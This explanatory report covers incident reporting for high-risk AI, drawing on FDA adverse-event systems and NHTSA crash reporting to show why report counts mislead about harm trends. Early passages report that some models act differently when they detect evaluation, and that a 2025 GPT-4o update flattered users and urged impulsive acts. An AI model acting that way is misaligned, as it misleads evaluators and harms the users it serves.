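# Incident reporting for high-risk AI systems as a way to track harm over time

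## What incident reports are and how they become a record of harm

An AI incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. A company or a member of the public submits it to an authority or another body that collects such reports. Medicine and aviation have relied on incident reports for decades, but the rules for AI are recent and few. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found that by May 2026 only the EU, California and New York had laws requiring incident reports specifically about AI, and New York's does not apply until 2027.

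Such laws can require reports from two kinds of organisation, providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its own work. If a software company sells a program that ranks emergency calls by urgency, the company is the provider and the ambulance service that uses the program is the deployer. The usefulness of a reporting rule depends on which of them has to report, whether outsiders can check that they did, and whether people can tell from the reports if harm is rising or falling.

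### Why tests before release miss some harms

Providers test their systems before release, but incident reports are still needed because tests miss some problems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the US standards agency NIST, draws on 87 papers and three workshops to explain why. Testers work in controlled conditions, unlike users. The same model can respond differently to the same input, so a model that passes a test once may fail it later. Some models can also detect that someone is evaluating them, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. Other faults take time to develop, such as reliance on outdated information, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among the problems that may appear only in real use.

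OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) documents one such miss almost day by day. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Before launch, the new version had generally done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and relied on the evaluations and the user trial. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

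Two days of real use revealed a problem that the tests had missed. OpenAI noticed, diagnosed and fixed it internally, and outsiders know the details because the company chose to publish them. A reporting duty makes such disclosure mandatory.

### From one event to a pattern

EU law treats emergency dispatch as a high-risk use of AI, so systems used for it face stricter duties. Suppose an ambulance service uses the call-ranking program described above, and one night the program ranks a stroke near the bottom of the queue. The ambulance arrives forty minutes late, and the patient loses the use of an arm.

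Somebody now has to connect the injury with the software. The program recorded no error that night, since it produced a ranking on time and in the right format. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. In this case, the patient's daughter complains and a supervisor looks up the call.

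The service knows little when it files its initial report, so the template that Sidhu and colleagues propose mainly covers what a reporter can reasonably supply: the system and its version, how the service was using it, the kind of harm, the rough number of people affected and any suspected causes. The reporter marks dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. The authority gives the report an ID, which later reports on the same event also carry, so that one late ambulance is not counted as three incidents.

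Someone then triages the reports, setting aside false alarms and ranking the rest by severity. AI incidents have no standard severity classification, so two authorities may rank the same event differently.

An investigator reconstructs the night from records: what the caller said, what the program returned, which version was running, and who had changed which settings. This works only if the service was keeping those records before anything went wrong. The logs show that the caller spoke through an interpreter and that the provider had released an update nine days earlier, but either fact could be a coincidence.

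One case can't settle that, but several might. Five other ambulance services have reported late responses since the update, and an analyst who compares the reports finds that most involve the new version and an interpreter. Regulators call such a pattern a safety signal. It justifies an investigation but doesn't prove the cause, since those services may simply take more calls through interpreters. The provider reruns old calls through both versions, finds the fault and withdraws the update, and the authority warns every other deployer. Ideally, someone then keeps counting late responses to see whether they stop.

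### What counts as an incident

The most widely shared definition comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

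- injury or other harm to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property (which takes in financial loss), to communities or to the environment

In this definition, "use" includes misuse. The definition includes the phrase "series of events" partly because many small incidents can add up to a serious one. The EU's AI Act requires reporting of "serious incidents", a term that covers a narrower set of more severe harms.

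If a dispatcher had heard the stroke caller's slurred speech, overridden the program's low ranking and sent an ambulance in time, the call would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The OECD definition does not count near misses as incidents. Perset and Aranda place them under a separate term, "AI hazard", which covers events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

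The software fault is the same in both versions of the story. An authority that collects only incidents would learn of it from the patient who lost the use of an arm, but not from the dispatcher who caught it. This is the main argument for collecting near misses as well. The main objection is the volume of reports. Sidhu and colleagues note that a wider duty may burden both the reporters and the authorities, especially where staff have to review each report by hand. Collectors differ on whether to include near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws largely on news stories, includes "near harm" in its definition of an incident, so its totals do not measure the same thing as a count under the OECD definition.

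### When an outsider can check a duty

An auditable obligation is a legal duty whose performance an outsider can check from records. It needs five things:

- a named duty-holder, so that provider and deployer cannot each point to the other
- an observable trigger, such as a death or a written complaint, which does not depend on the duty-holder's own opinion of how things are going
- a deadline
- a preserved record, in a form that makes later tampering detectable
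- someone with the right to inspect that record

Suppose a rule requires the provider of an AI system to notify the authority within ten days of receiving any complaint that the system contributed to a death or serious injury, to keep the complaint and the system's logs for five years, and to hand both over on request. An inspector can check whether the provider met the deadline by comparing the dates on the complaints with the dates on the filings. If the rule said only "Monitor your system responsibly", the inspector would have to judge what counts as responsible.

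Both rules are made up, but the vague one is close to how some companies describe their own practice. Sidhu and colleagues read the public safety frameworks of eleven AI developers. About half described a dedicated process for responding to incidents, and some, including OpenAI and Cohere, mentioned a response plan without operational details. The companies may well do more internally than they publish, but outsiders can't check.

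Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to measure how much of this work is visible from outside. They took cases from the AI Incident Database for 2020 to 2026 and looked for evidence of the steps that three governance frameworks call for. In 77.1% of the incidents, they found no evidence of post-market monitoring, the EU AI Act's term for a provider's planned collection of data on how its system performs once in use. This figure is better read as a measure of how little an outsider can confirm than as the share of providers that broke the law, because the EU adopted the Act only in 2024 and a provider can monitor a system without anyone outside noticing. They also found far higher compliance with the Act's provisions where internal monitoring had detected the incident (87.5%) than where outsiders had detected it (5.3%). Some of that gap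 is probably built into the comparison, because detection by internal monitoring is itself evidence of monitoring.

Even when the duty to report is well drafted, inspectors can miss some harms. They can catch late or missing reports by comparing complaints with filings, but not harms that nobody complained about. Finding those harms requires a second source, such as hospital records or court cases.

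### What a rising count can mean

Suppose that every duty-holder complies and the number of reports doubles in a year. That alone does not show that the systems have become more dangerous. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, a raw count mixes together how much people use a system, how often use leads to harm, and how often anyone reports the harm:

$$\text{reports} = \text{exposure} \times \text{harm rate} \times \text{reporting rate}$$

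Exposure is the amount of use, which an analyst can count in people, decisions, conversations or miles. Mengesha and colleagues define it as the opportunity for harm to occur. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, and the reporting rate is the share of harmful events that somebody reports. Exposure times the harm rate gives the number of harmful events, and multiplying that by the reporting rate gives the number of reports. This holds by definition as long as each report stands for one real event, so the authority has to remove duplicates and false alarms first.

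In the ambulance example, reports might rise from 100 to 200 in two quite different ways:

| | Calls ranked | Reporting rate | Reports | Harmful events | Harmful events per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,000,000 | 10% | 100 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Year 2, if use triples | 3,000,000 | 10% | 200 | 2,000 | 0.67 |
| Year 2, if the reporting rate doubles | 1,000,000 | 20% | 200 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

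If incident reports double while use triples and the share of incidents reported stays the same, the harm rate has fallen by a third. Twice as many patients have still been harmed, so a regulator who cares about total harm and an engineer who cares about the software can correctly draw opposite conclusions from the same figures. If use stays flat and reports double only because people report incidents twice as often, neither the harm rate nor the total harm has changed.

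The 10% in the table is arbitrary, and for a trend it doesn't matter. Dividing one year by the other gives

$$\text{change in harm rate} = \frac{\text{change in reports}}{\text{change in exposure} \times \text{change in reporting rate}}$$

where each change is a ratio of the later year to the earlier. With use tripling this is 2 / (3 × 1), or two thirds, whether people report 2% of harms or 50%. Mengesha and colleagues rely on the same property when they compare periods: a bias that stays constant cancels out.

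The weak point is the assumption that the reporting rate stays constant. If the reporting rate in the second row had fallen by more than a third, the harm rate would have risen. We cannot rule this out from reports alone, because both the reporting rate and the harm rate are then unknown. Reporting rates are probably least stable when people most want to know the trend, such as just after a new law or a widely covered lawsuit.

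When counts are small, reports can also double by chance. If six reports fell at random across two identical years, the second year would get at least four of them, and so at least twice as many as the first, about 34% of the time.

### What a trend needs besides reports

Longitudinal monitoring means measuring the same harm in the same way over successive periods to reveal any trend. It first requires a consistent definition of an incident. If a faulty version of a system misranks forty calls in a week, that could count as one incident or forty. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, but either count can show a trend if it is used throughout. When a regulator changes the rules, as Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out for self-driving cars in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, anyone comparing the periods has to allow for the change in what companies report.

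Analysts also need to know which system and version each report concerns. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch, and the sycophantic one was live for less than a week. A complaint that mentions only "GPT-4o" cannot be matched to that version without at least a date. Yet the OECD's model form, set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), makes both the version and the date optional. Only seven of its 29 items are mandatory: a title, a description, supporting material, information about the submitter, the system's link to the incident, the severity and the type of harm. The form requires so little because anyone can submit it, and a bystander rarely knows a version number. Sidhu and colleagues make the model's name and version mandatory in their template, which suits a provider better than a bystander.

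Exposure data are harder to get. The OECD form has an optional field for how widely a system is used, but it offers only broad bands: a pilot project, a company or city, a sector or country, and several sectors or countries. Use of the call-ranking program could triple without moving it into a new band. The operator usually holds the actual figures and, as Lin and colleagues observe, may have an interest in what they show. The kind of use also matters. If the ambulance service begins sending the program only its hardest calls, harm per call will rise even though the software is the same. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three sorts of information used in monitoring after release: how other products incorporate a model, how people use those products, and what impacts and incidents follow. Incident reports supply only part of the information on impacts and incidents.

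Finally, someone has to find out what happened to the people affected, sometimes long after the event. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) recommends that monitoring of health AI eventually extend to patients' outcomes, and warns that separate organisations hold the data. In the ambulance case, the provider knows what its program returned, the ambulance service knows when the crew arrived, and the hospital knows whether the patient recovered. If nobody combines those records and the patient dies three weeks later, the incident file will still show only a forty-minute delay.

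## Drugs and medical devices: finding a pattern in scattered reports

Drug regulators also work with incomplete files like these. In the United States, companies, hospitals, doctors and patients report adverse events to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An adverse event is harm to a patient who was using a product, whether or not the product caused it. In March 2026 the FDA said it receives about six million reports a year across everything it regulates, from vaccines to animal food.

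### Who has to report

A drug's manufacturer is legally required to tell the FDA within 15 days about any adverse event that is both serious and absent from the drug's label. Doctors, pharmacists and patients may report to the company or directly to the FDA, but for most drugs the law doesn't require them to.

The reporting rules for devices cover more parties. Manufacturers, importers and the facilities that use devices all have to report, according to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). A manufacturer has 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

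The malfunction rule makes many near misses reportable. If the ambulance service's call-ranking program were a medical device, its provider would have to report the misranked stroke call on learning of it, even if a dispatcher had caught the error in time.

Hospitals also have a duty to report, but manufacturers file more than 95% of device reports, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The FDA therefore learns of most device failures from the companies that stand to lose the most from them. To hear from clinicians more directly, the FDA also runs MedSun, a network of over 300 clinical facilities, according to an FDA newsletter of August 2026.

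Outsiders can check part of this duty, because device reports include the date the manufacturer learned of the event. In 2025, Alexander Everhart of Washington University and colleagues used those dates to see how many of about 4.4 million reports met the deadline. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, 71% arrived on time, 4.5% took between 31 and 180 days, 9.1% took more than 180 days, and 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those for the highest-risk class of device were late, compared with 6.9% for the lowest, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*.

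This check relies on dates that manufacturers supply, and it can't uncover events they never reported, though an inspection sometimes can. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists (2025), the device maker Becton Dickinson said its reports in the study came from a review of two million old service records, and it linked the review to an inspection in March 2020. A plot of reports by arrival date would show a jump in that period, although the events were older.

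For years the FDA also let some device makers send quarterly spreadsheets, which the public could not see, instead of individual reports. Companies reported more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions this way in 2017 alone, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm*. The agency ended the programme in 2019, but a BMJ study described in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) found that it had kept allowing summary reports through unpublished exemptions. In 11% of the summary reports, the company had wrongly recorded only one event, so anyone adding them up would miss nearly 12,000 events.

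### What the public can look up

Until 2026, people searched for drug reports in a database called FAERS and for device reports in another called MAUDE. The FDA updated FAERS quarterly until it announced a faster schedule in 2025. In March 2026 it launched a single replacement for both databases, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which publishes reports as they come in. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that companies' reporting duties stayed the same.

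The FDA planned to move device reports into AEMS by the end of May. But in mid-July, *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still used MAUDE and described it as updated monthly, so the move may have been delayed.

A device report contains a free-text account of the event, fields for the product, date and outcome, and codes for what went wrong. Users can search MAUDE by criteria such as brand, model number or product problem. Boldrick and Fitzgerald (2026), in *A Medical Device Manufacturer's First Introduction to the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring*, note that a MAUDE search covers only the previous ten years and returns at most 500 records. AEMS has reports going back to 1986.

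A longer history of reports helps with trends only if the codes keep the same meaning. The FDA takes its device codes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, and IMDRF (2026) accepted 128 changes to them in one annual cycle. When a new code splits an old category in two, the number of reports under the old code falls even if nothing has changed for patients.

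### Disproportionality analysis

None of these databases records how many people used a product without trouble, so an analyst can't calculate a harm rate from them. Disproportionality analysis instead compares a product's reports with reports about other products. If an event appears in a much larger share of that product's reports, it may be linked to the product.

The analyst picks a product and an event, removes duplicate reports, and sorts the rest into four cells:

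| | Reports that name the event | Reports that do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product | *a* = 20 | *b* = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other products | *c* = 1,000 | *d* = 199,000 | 200,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the event's share of the product's reports divided by its share of all other reports:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)} = \frac{20/1{,}000}{1{,}000/200{,}000} = \frac{0.02}{0.005} = 4$$

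At the share found among other products, 1,000 reports would include five that name the event. This product has 20.

The 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from about 2.6 to 6.2, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. A common rule of thumb flags a product and event when there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts differ from what chance would produce, is at least 4 (here it is about 44).

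An analyst who screens thousands of products against thousands of events will still get many false alarms, so somebody has to read the 20 reports. The reader checks whether the event began after the patient started the product, whether the patient was taking something else known to cause it, and whether the illness under treatment could explain it. The FDA publishes a running list of the potential signals it has found, *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*.

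### Why a ratio of 4 does not mean four times the risk

A ratio of 4 is a safety signal, and the formula for report counts explains why it can't be a risk estimate. The number of reports that name the event is exposure times harm rate times reporting rate, or *N* × *h* × *r*. The product's reports of every kind come to *N* × *T*, where *T* is the number of reports per unit of exposure. Dividing one by the other removes *N*, which leaves

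$$\text{PRR} = \frac{h_1 r_1 / T_1}{h_0 r_0 / T_0}$$

where 1 marks the product and 0 marks all the others.

The ratio can be calculated without knowing how many people used the product. As a result, it would be 4 whether the product had ten thousand users or ten million, although the danger to each user would be very different.

The ratio also depends on *T*, which includes complaints unrelated to the event. Suppose the manufacturer fixes an unrelated fault and the product's other reports fall from 980 to 480. The event now makes up 20 of 500 reports, or 4%, and the PRR doubles to 8, although the product has become safer. If instead 1,000 more people report broken packaging, the event's share falls to 1% and the PRR drops to 2, which could hide a real problem.

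Publicity affects the reporting rate. If a television programme leads doctors to report this event three times as often for this product, 20 reports become 60, and the PRR rises from 4 to about 11.5 with no additional patients harmed. In New Zealand in 2008, press coverage of complaints about a reformulated thyroid tablet led to a surge in reports, although the active ingredient had not changed. Some of those patients may well have felt worse, but nobody could tell the size of the problem from the number of reports.

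Real-time publication might strengthen this effect. Morgan Lewis expects advocacy groups and plaintiffs' lawyers to run their own analyses in AEMS. If their findings make the news, they could prompt more reports, which would appear in later analyses.

### How much goes unreported

The best-known estimate of missing reports comes from Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*. They reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had looked intensively for drug reactions in a hospital or general practice, then checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

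Reports show how harm changes over time only if the reporting rate stays steady, so the range of rates matters more than the median for tracking a trend. The middle half of reporting rates in these studies runs from 2% to 18%, and a system whose rate rose from 2% to 18% would receive nine times as many reports of the same amount of harm. The studies differ in place and method, so they don't establish that any one system's rate varies that much over time. They are also old, and they measure mostly voluntary reports from health workers rather than a company's compliance with a legal duty.

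Even serious reactions often go unreported. In five general-practice studies, the median under-reporting rate was 80% for serious reactions, compared with 95% for all reactions. In five hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was 95%.

*Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* gives two examples of how widely reporting rates vary. Over six years, Canada had 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches, and its national programme received reports of 4% of them. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs. Because rates vary this much, a country or hospital with more reports may simply have staff who report more diligently.

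### Starting from the users

In active surveillance, analysts start with everyone who received a product and look for harm among them, without waiting for anyone to report it. In England, researchers have used prescription records to identify patients on selected new drugs, then sent questionnaires to their doctors. The FDA's Sentinel system, fully launched in 2016, queries insurance claims and health records, which stay with the organisations that hold them.

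For the product with the PRR of 4, an analyst could use dispensing records to find 50,000 people who started it and 50,000 similar people who started an alternative. The analyst decides in advance which diagnoses will count as the event, then follows both groups for a year. If 30 people in the first group and 15 in the second have the event, the rates are 6 and 3 per 10,000. The product's users had twice the risk, or three additional cases per 10,000 people. The PRR justified a closer look, but reading it as the relative risk would have overstated that risk by a factor of two.

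Repeating the same query every year gives a trend that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. The analyst has to adjust for recorded differences between the two groups, but the groups may still differ in ways the records don't capture, such as how ill they were to begin with.

Researchers can also use active surveillance to measure under-reporting. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared spontaneous reports of reactions to two eye medicines, per 10,000 daily doses sold, with the reactions an active study found per 10,000 doses used.

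Reports are still needed because an analyst has to know which event to look for. Many signals still begin with a clinician who thinks an event might be worth reporting, according to *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists*, a 2026 review.

Active surveillance also needs a record of who was exposed. Pharmacies record every drug they dispense, but when an algorithm analyzes a scan, the patient's file may include the radiologist's conclusion without mentioning the algorithm or its version. To use this method for medical AI, hospitals would have to start recording both.

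### What the FDA has received about AI-enabled devices

Babic and colleagues made the first systematic study of the FDA's reports on AI-enabled devices. They linked 823 devices the agency had cleared to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products account for 63% of the reports: a laboratory system that identifies microbes (319) and a blood glucose monitor that works through a phone app (275). The paper also attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices. This seems inconsistent with its table, in which the four largest product categories account for 776 reports, or 82%.

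A few products dominate the reports. Babic and colleagues do not call them the most dangerous, because the database does not record how much each product is used and their makers may be more diligent about reporting. A platform for monitoring patients' hearts remotely had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the right people, a failure that could kill someone if it recurred.

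None of the 943 reports gives the location of the event. This is a particular problem with AI, because a model that works well on one hospital's patients may do badly on another's. The date is missing from 32% of the reports, compared with 22% for devices in general, and the reporter's occupation is missing from 30%, compared with 13%.

Some of the fields that companies did fill in are misleading. The database listed two deaths, both of people who used the glucose monitor. In one case the family said the death had nothing to do with the device, and in the other nothing indicated that the device was involved. Another company filed an injury report after a heart analysis wrongly came back negative, then traced the mistake to a human analyst.

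In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched MAUDE for 903 AI-enabled devices and found reports on only 52. They also searched safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries. Of the 43 devices that companies had recalled, 22 appeared in neither source. Ren and colleagues matched records by device and manufacturer names, so they may have missed some, but about half of the recalled devices seem to have had no public report that could have warned an outsider before the recall. FDA rules also allowed makers of 552 of the 903 devices to report certain malfunctions in grouped summaries instead of individually.

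### A surgical navigation device before and after AI

*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Reuters, 2026) examined the reports on one device, the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the device's first three years or so on the market. In 2021, Acclarent, which sold the device, announced that its software would use machine learning. The FDA has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events.

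According to those reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. One surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both stroke patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries.

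Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" that the device or its AI had caused any of the injuries. Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits and says in court filings that it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it.

Integra is right about what a report can prove, but its reply doesn't explain the increase. Reports rose from eight in three years to 100 in about four, or roughly nine times as many per year. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the harm rate need not have changed. If use only doubled, reports per operation rose more than fourfold, because harm became more common, was reported more often, or both. The number of operations performed with each version of the software would do much to show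 whether the harm rate rose, but the FDA's reports don't include it.

### Telling an AI error from any other fault

Reuters also counted at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about devices on the FDA's list of AI-enabled products. At least 115 mention software, algorithms or programming. The rest may concern dead batteries and broken cables, or they may include AI errors that nobody recognised.

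The codes used to classify device incidents do little to separate AI failures from ordinary software failures. IMDRF's 2026 coding guide includes an invented case in which AI software fails to flag pneumonia on the chest X-ray of a 73-year-old with chronic lung disease, who ends up in intensive care. The guide codes the device problem as "False Negative Result" and the component as "Computer Software". An ordinary program that missed the same pneumonia could receive the same two codes.

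AI appears only in the codes for the manufacturer's investigation, which traced the error to training data with too few elderly patients with other illnesses. A reader can therefore identify an AI error if the manufacturer investigates, finds such a cause and codes it correctly. Until then, the codes don't distinguish the report from thousands of others. In device reports received between April and August 2026, openFDA, the agency's public data service, lists 156,996 uses of the code for incorrect or imprecise results and 11,850 of the code for a computer software problem. Reporters used another code 15,295 times to indicate that no suitable term was available.

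Even after a manufacturer investigates, outsiders may not be able to tell whether its device failed. Reuters found at least 16 reports that AI-assisted heart monitors made by Medtronic had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic said that it had reviewed all 16 and that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to the way the data were displayed but declined to explain fully what had happened in each, and nobody without access to its records can check its conclusions.

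Software versions are just as hard to trace. In the pneumonia example, the fault occurred only in version 2.3, after an update meant to improve the detection of other conditions. That is the most useful fact in the account for anyone trying to stop the harm, but it appears only in the free text. The searchable MAUDE fields that Boldrick and Fitzgerald list include the model number and the unique device identifier but not the software version. A standalone program's identifier can include its version, which would help if reporters always entered the identifier in full.

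Analysts can try to recover such details from the free text. *Evidence-based clinical engineering* describes a language model that researchers trained on 2,964 hand-labelled MAUDE reports to identify reports about health information technology. Today's models could read the whole database far more thoroughly, but they couldn't supply a version number that the reporter left out.

Better forms would not be enough to catch one kind of AI fault, because it doesn't show in any single case. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. The prediction is not a malfunction for any one healthy patient, since it allows a 20% chance that the patient is healthy. The device is plainly wrong about the group, but no doctor has an event to report. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers file quarterly updates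 on how their devices perform and on any significant change to the training data or the conditions of use. Companies would then have to look for such faults themselves, and the FDA would need some way to check that they had.

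## Crash reports for automated vehicles

A car crash is easier to notice than a misread scan, because it leaves damage and usually a witness or a recording. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began requiring companies to report crashes involving driving automation. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) went to 108 companies, including carmakers, software firms and ride-hailing services, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). By May 2026 the order listed 106 companies.

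### Who reports, and which crashes count

The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving, at least under some conditions, as in Waymo's driverless taxis. A Level 2 driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and brake at the same time, but a human has to keep watching the road.

The duty to report applies to the manufacturers and fleet operators that NHTSA has named, so it covers both providers and deployers. Ordinary drivers and companies that NHTSA has not named do not have to report.

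NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, defines a crash as any physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A vehicle that swerves and makes two others collide counts as part of the crash even if it touches neither. A crash must be reported only if the vehicle's automation was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the moment it ended. A company therefore still has to report a crash if the driver took over just before impact.

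| What happened | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report |
| Other property damage above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Lesser damage, if the ADS vehicle crashed alone or struck something | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

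The reporting deadline runs from when the company has "notice" of a crash. Any customer complaint, news story or lawsuit alleging such a crash counts as notice, even if the company hasn't verified the allegation. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The order doesn't cover near misses. In 2026, some commenters asked NHTSA to add them, and the agency refused because it would create extra work for companies.

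### What the public can see

NHTSA posts the reports online and updates them monthly. It removes personal details, and companies can ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and all or part of the written account of the crash.

An outsider would most want those three items after a death. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified three more fatal US crashes in which Tesla had reported one of its driver-assistance systems as engaged, and questioned how much the public could learn from the redacted records. If a company withholds all three items, readers can still see that somebody died while the system was on, but they can't see what the system did or compare the version involved with the previous one.

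### The 2025 amendment and the order's status

The first version of the order gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes and required an update on the tenth day, according to Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021). The current version, which took effect on 16 June 2025, extended the one-day deadline to five days. NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed, and added the $1,000 threshold for minor ADS crashes. The agency estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319.

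Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* welcomed the order's survival but criticised the exemptions, and said the new version did little about companies that underreport. The new version may even make underreporting harder to spot, because it dropped the monthly report that companies had to file even if they had no crashes. A company can now hide a crash by filing nothing, when before it would have had to file a false report.

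The amendment also made crash totals from before and after it hard to compare. If a van bumped into a stationary robotaxi at a red light and caused $500 of damage, the robotaxi's operator had to report the crash in May 2025 but not in July. The total would therefore have fallen even if nothing had changed on the road. Anyone comparing the two periods has to use crashes that were reportable in both, such as those with an airbag deployment. NHTSA knows about this problem, and when commenters asked it to change the 30-second window, it replied that a significant change could make reporting trends harder to compare.

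The order is set to run until April 2028, but NHTSA also needs approval from the White House budget office to collect the data. In May 2026 it requested a three-year extension of that approval (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). Reporting has continued; *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) uses a data release that runs to August. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. It had expected to propose one in November 2025 (Mondaq, *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*), but in May 2026 it said it was still planning to do so.

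### Why crash counts can't rank companies

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, read the reports on 736 public-road crashes in which an automated driving system was engaged. They estimated that only 22% were serious enough for an ordinary driver to have called the police. Waymo had 89 of these more serious crashes, Cruise 50, Zoox 10 and all other companies together 10 (Carrier Management, 2026).

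Waymo had nearly nine times as many crashes as Zoox on that list, but it also drove far more. Of Waymo's 89 crashes, 64 involved its driverless cars, which drove about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.3 crashes per million miles. If Zoox had driven two million miles (an invented figure), its 10 crashes would give it a higher rate, 5 per million miles. The researchers couldn't calculate Zoox's real rate because only Waymo had published enough mileage data.

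Commenters asked NHTSA in 2026 to collect mileage under the order. The agency declined, saying that the order is an early-warning system that wasn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons and that NHTSA can request mileage when it investigates a company. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, complained that the data have limited use because they aren't adjusted for the number of vehicles or miles, though its own members could supply some of those figures.

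Incident counts and rates can move in different directions. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided automated-vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database by autonomous miles driven in California. The monthly count rose slightly while the rate per mile fell, although neither trend was distinguishable from chance. The incidents came from several jurisdictions and the miles only from California, so the two didn't fully match.

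Even if each fleet's mileage were known, a ranking would have to account for where the fleet drives. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco streets it serves, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. A company that moved its whole fleet from Phoenix to San Francisco should expect more than three times as many injury crashes, even if its software stayed the same.

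Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they detect. A robotaxi's sensors pick up very slight contact, and in 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. The maker of a privately owned car with Level 2 assistance may not learn of a crash unless the car transmits data or somebody complains. Tesla accounts for most Level 2 reports. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile, but better crash detection could also contribute to Tesla's share.

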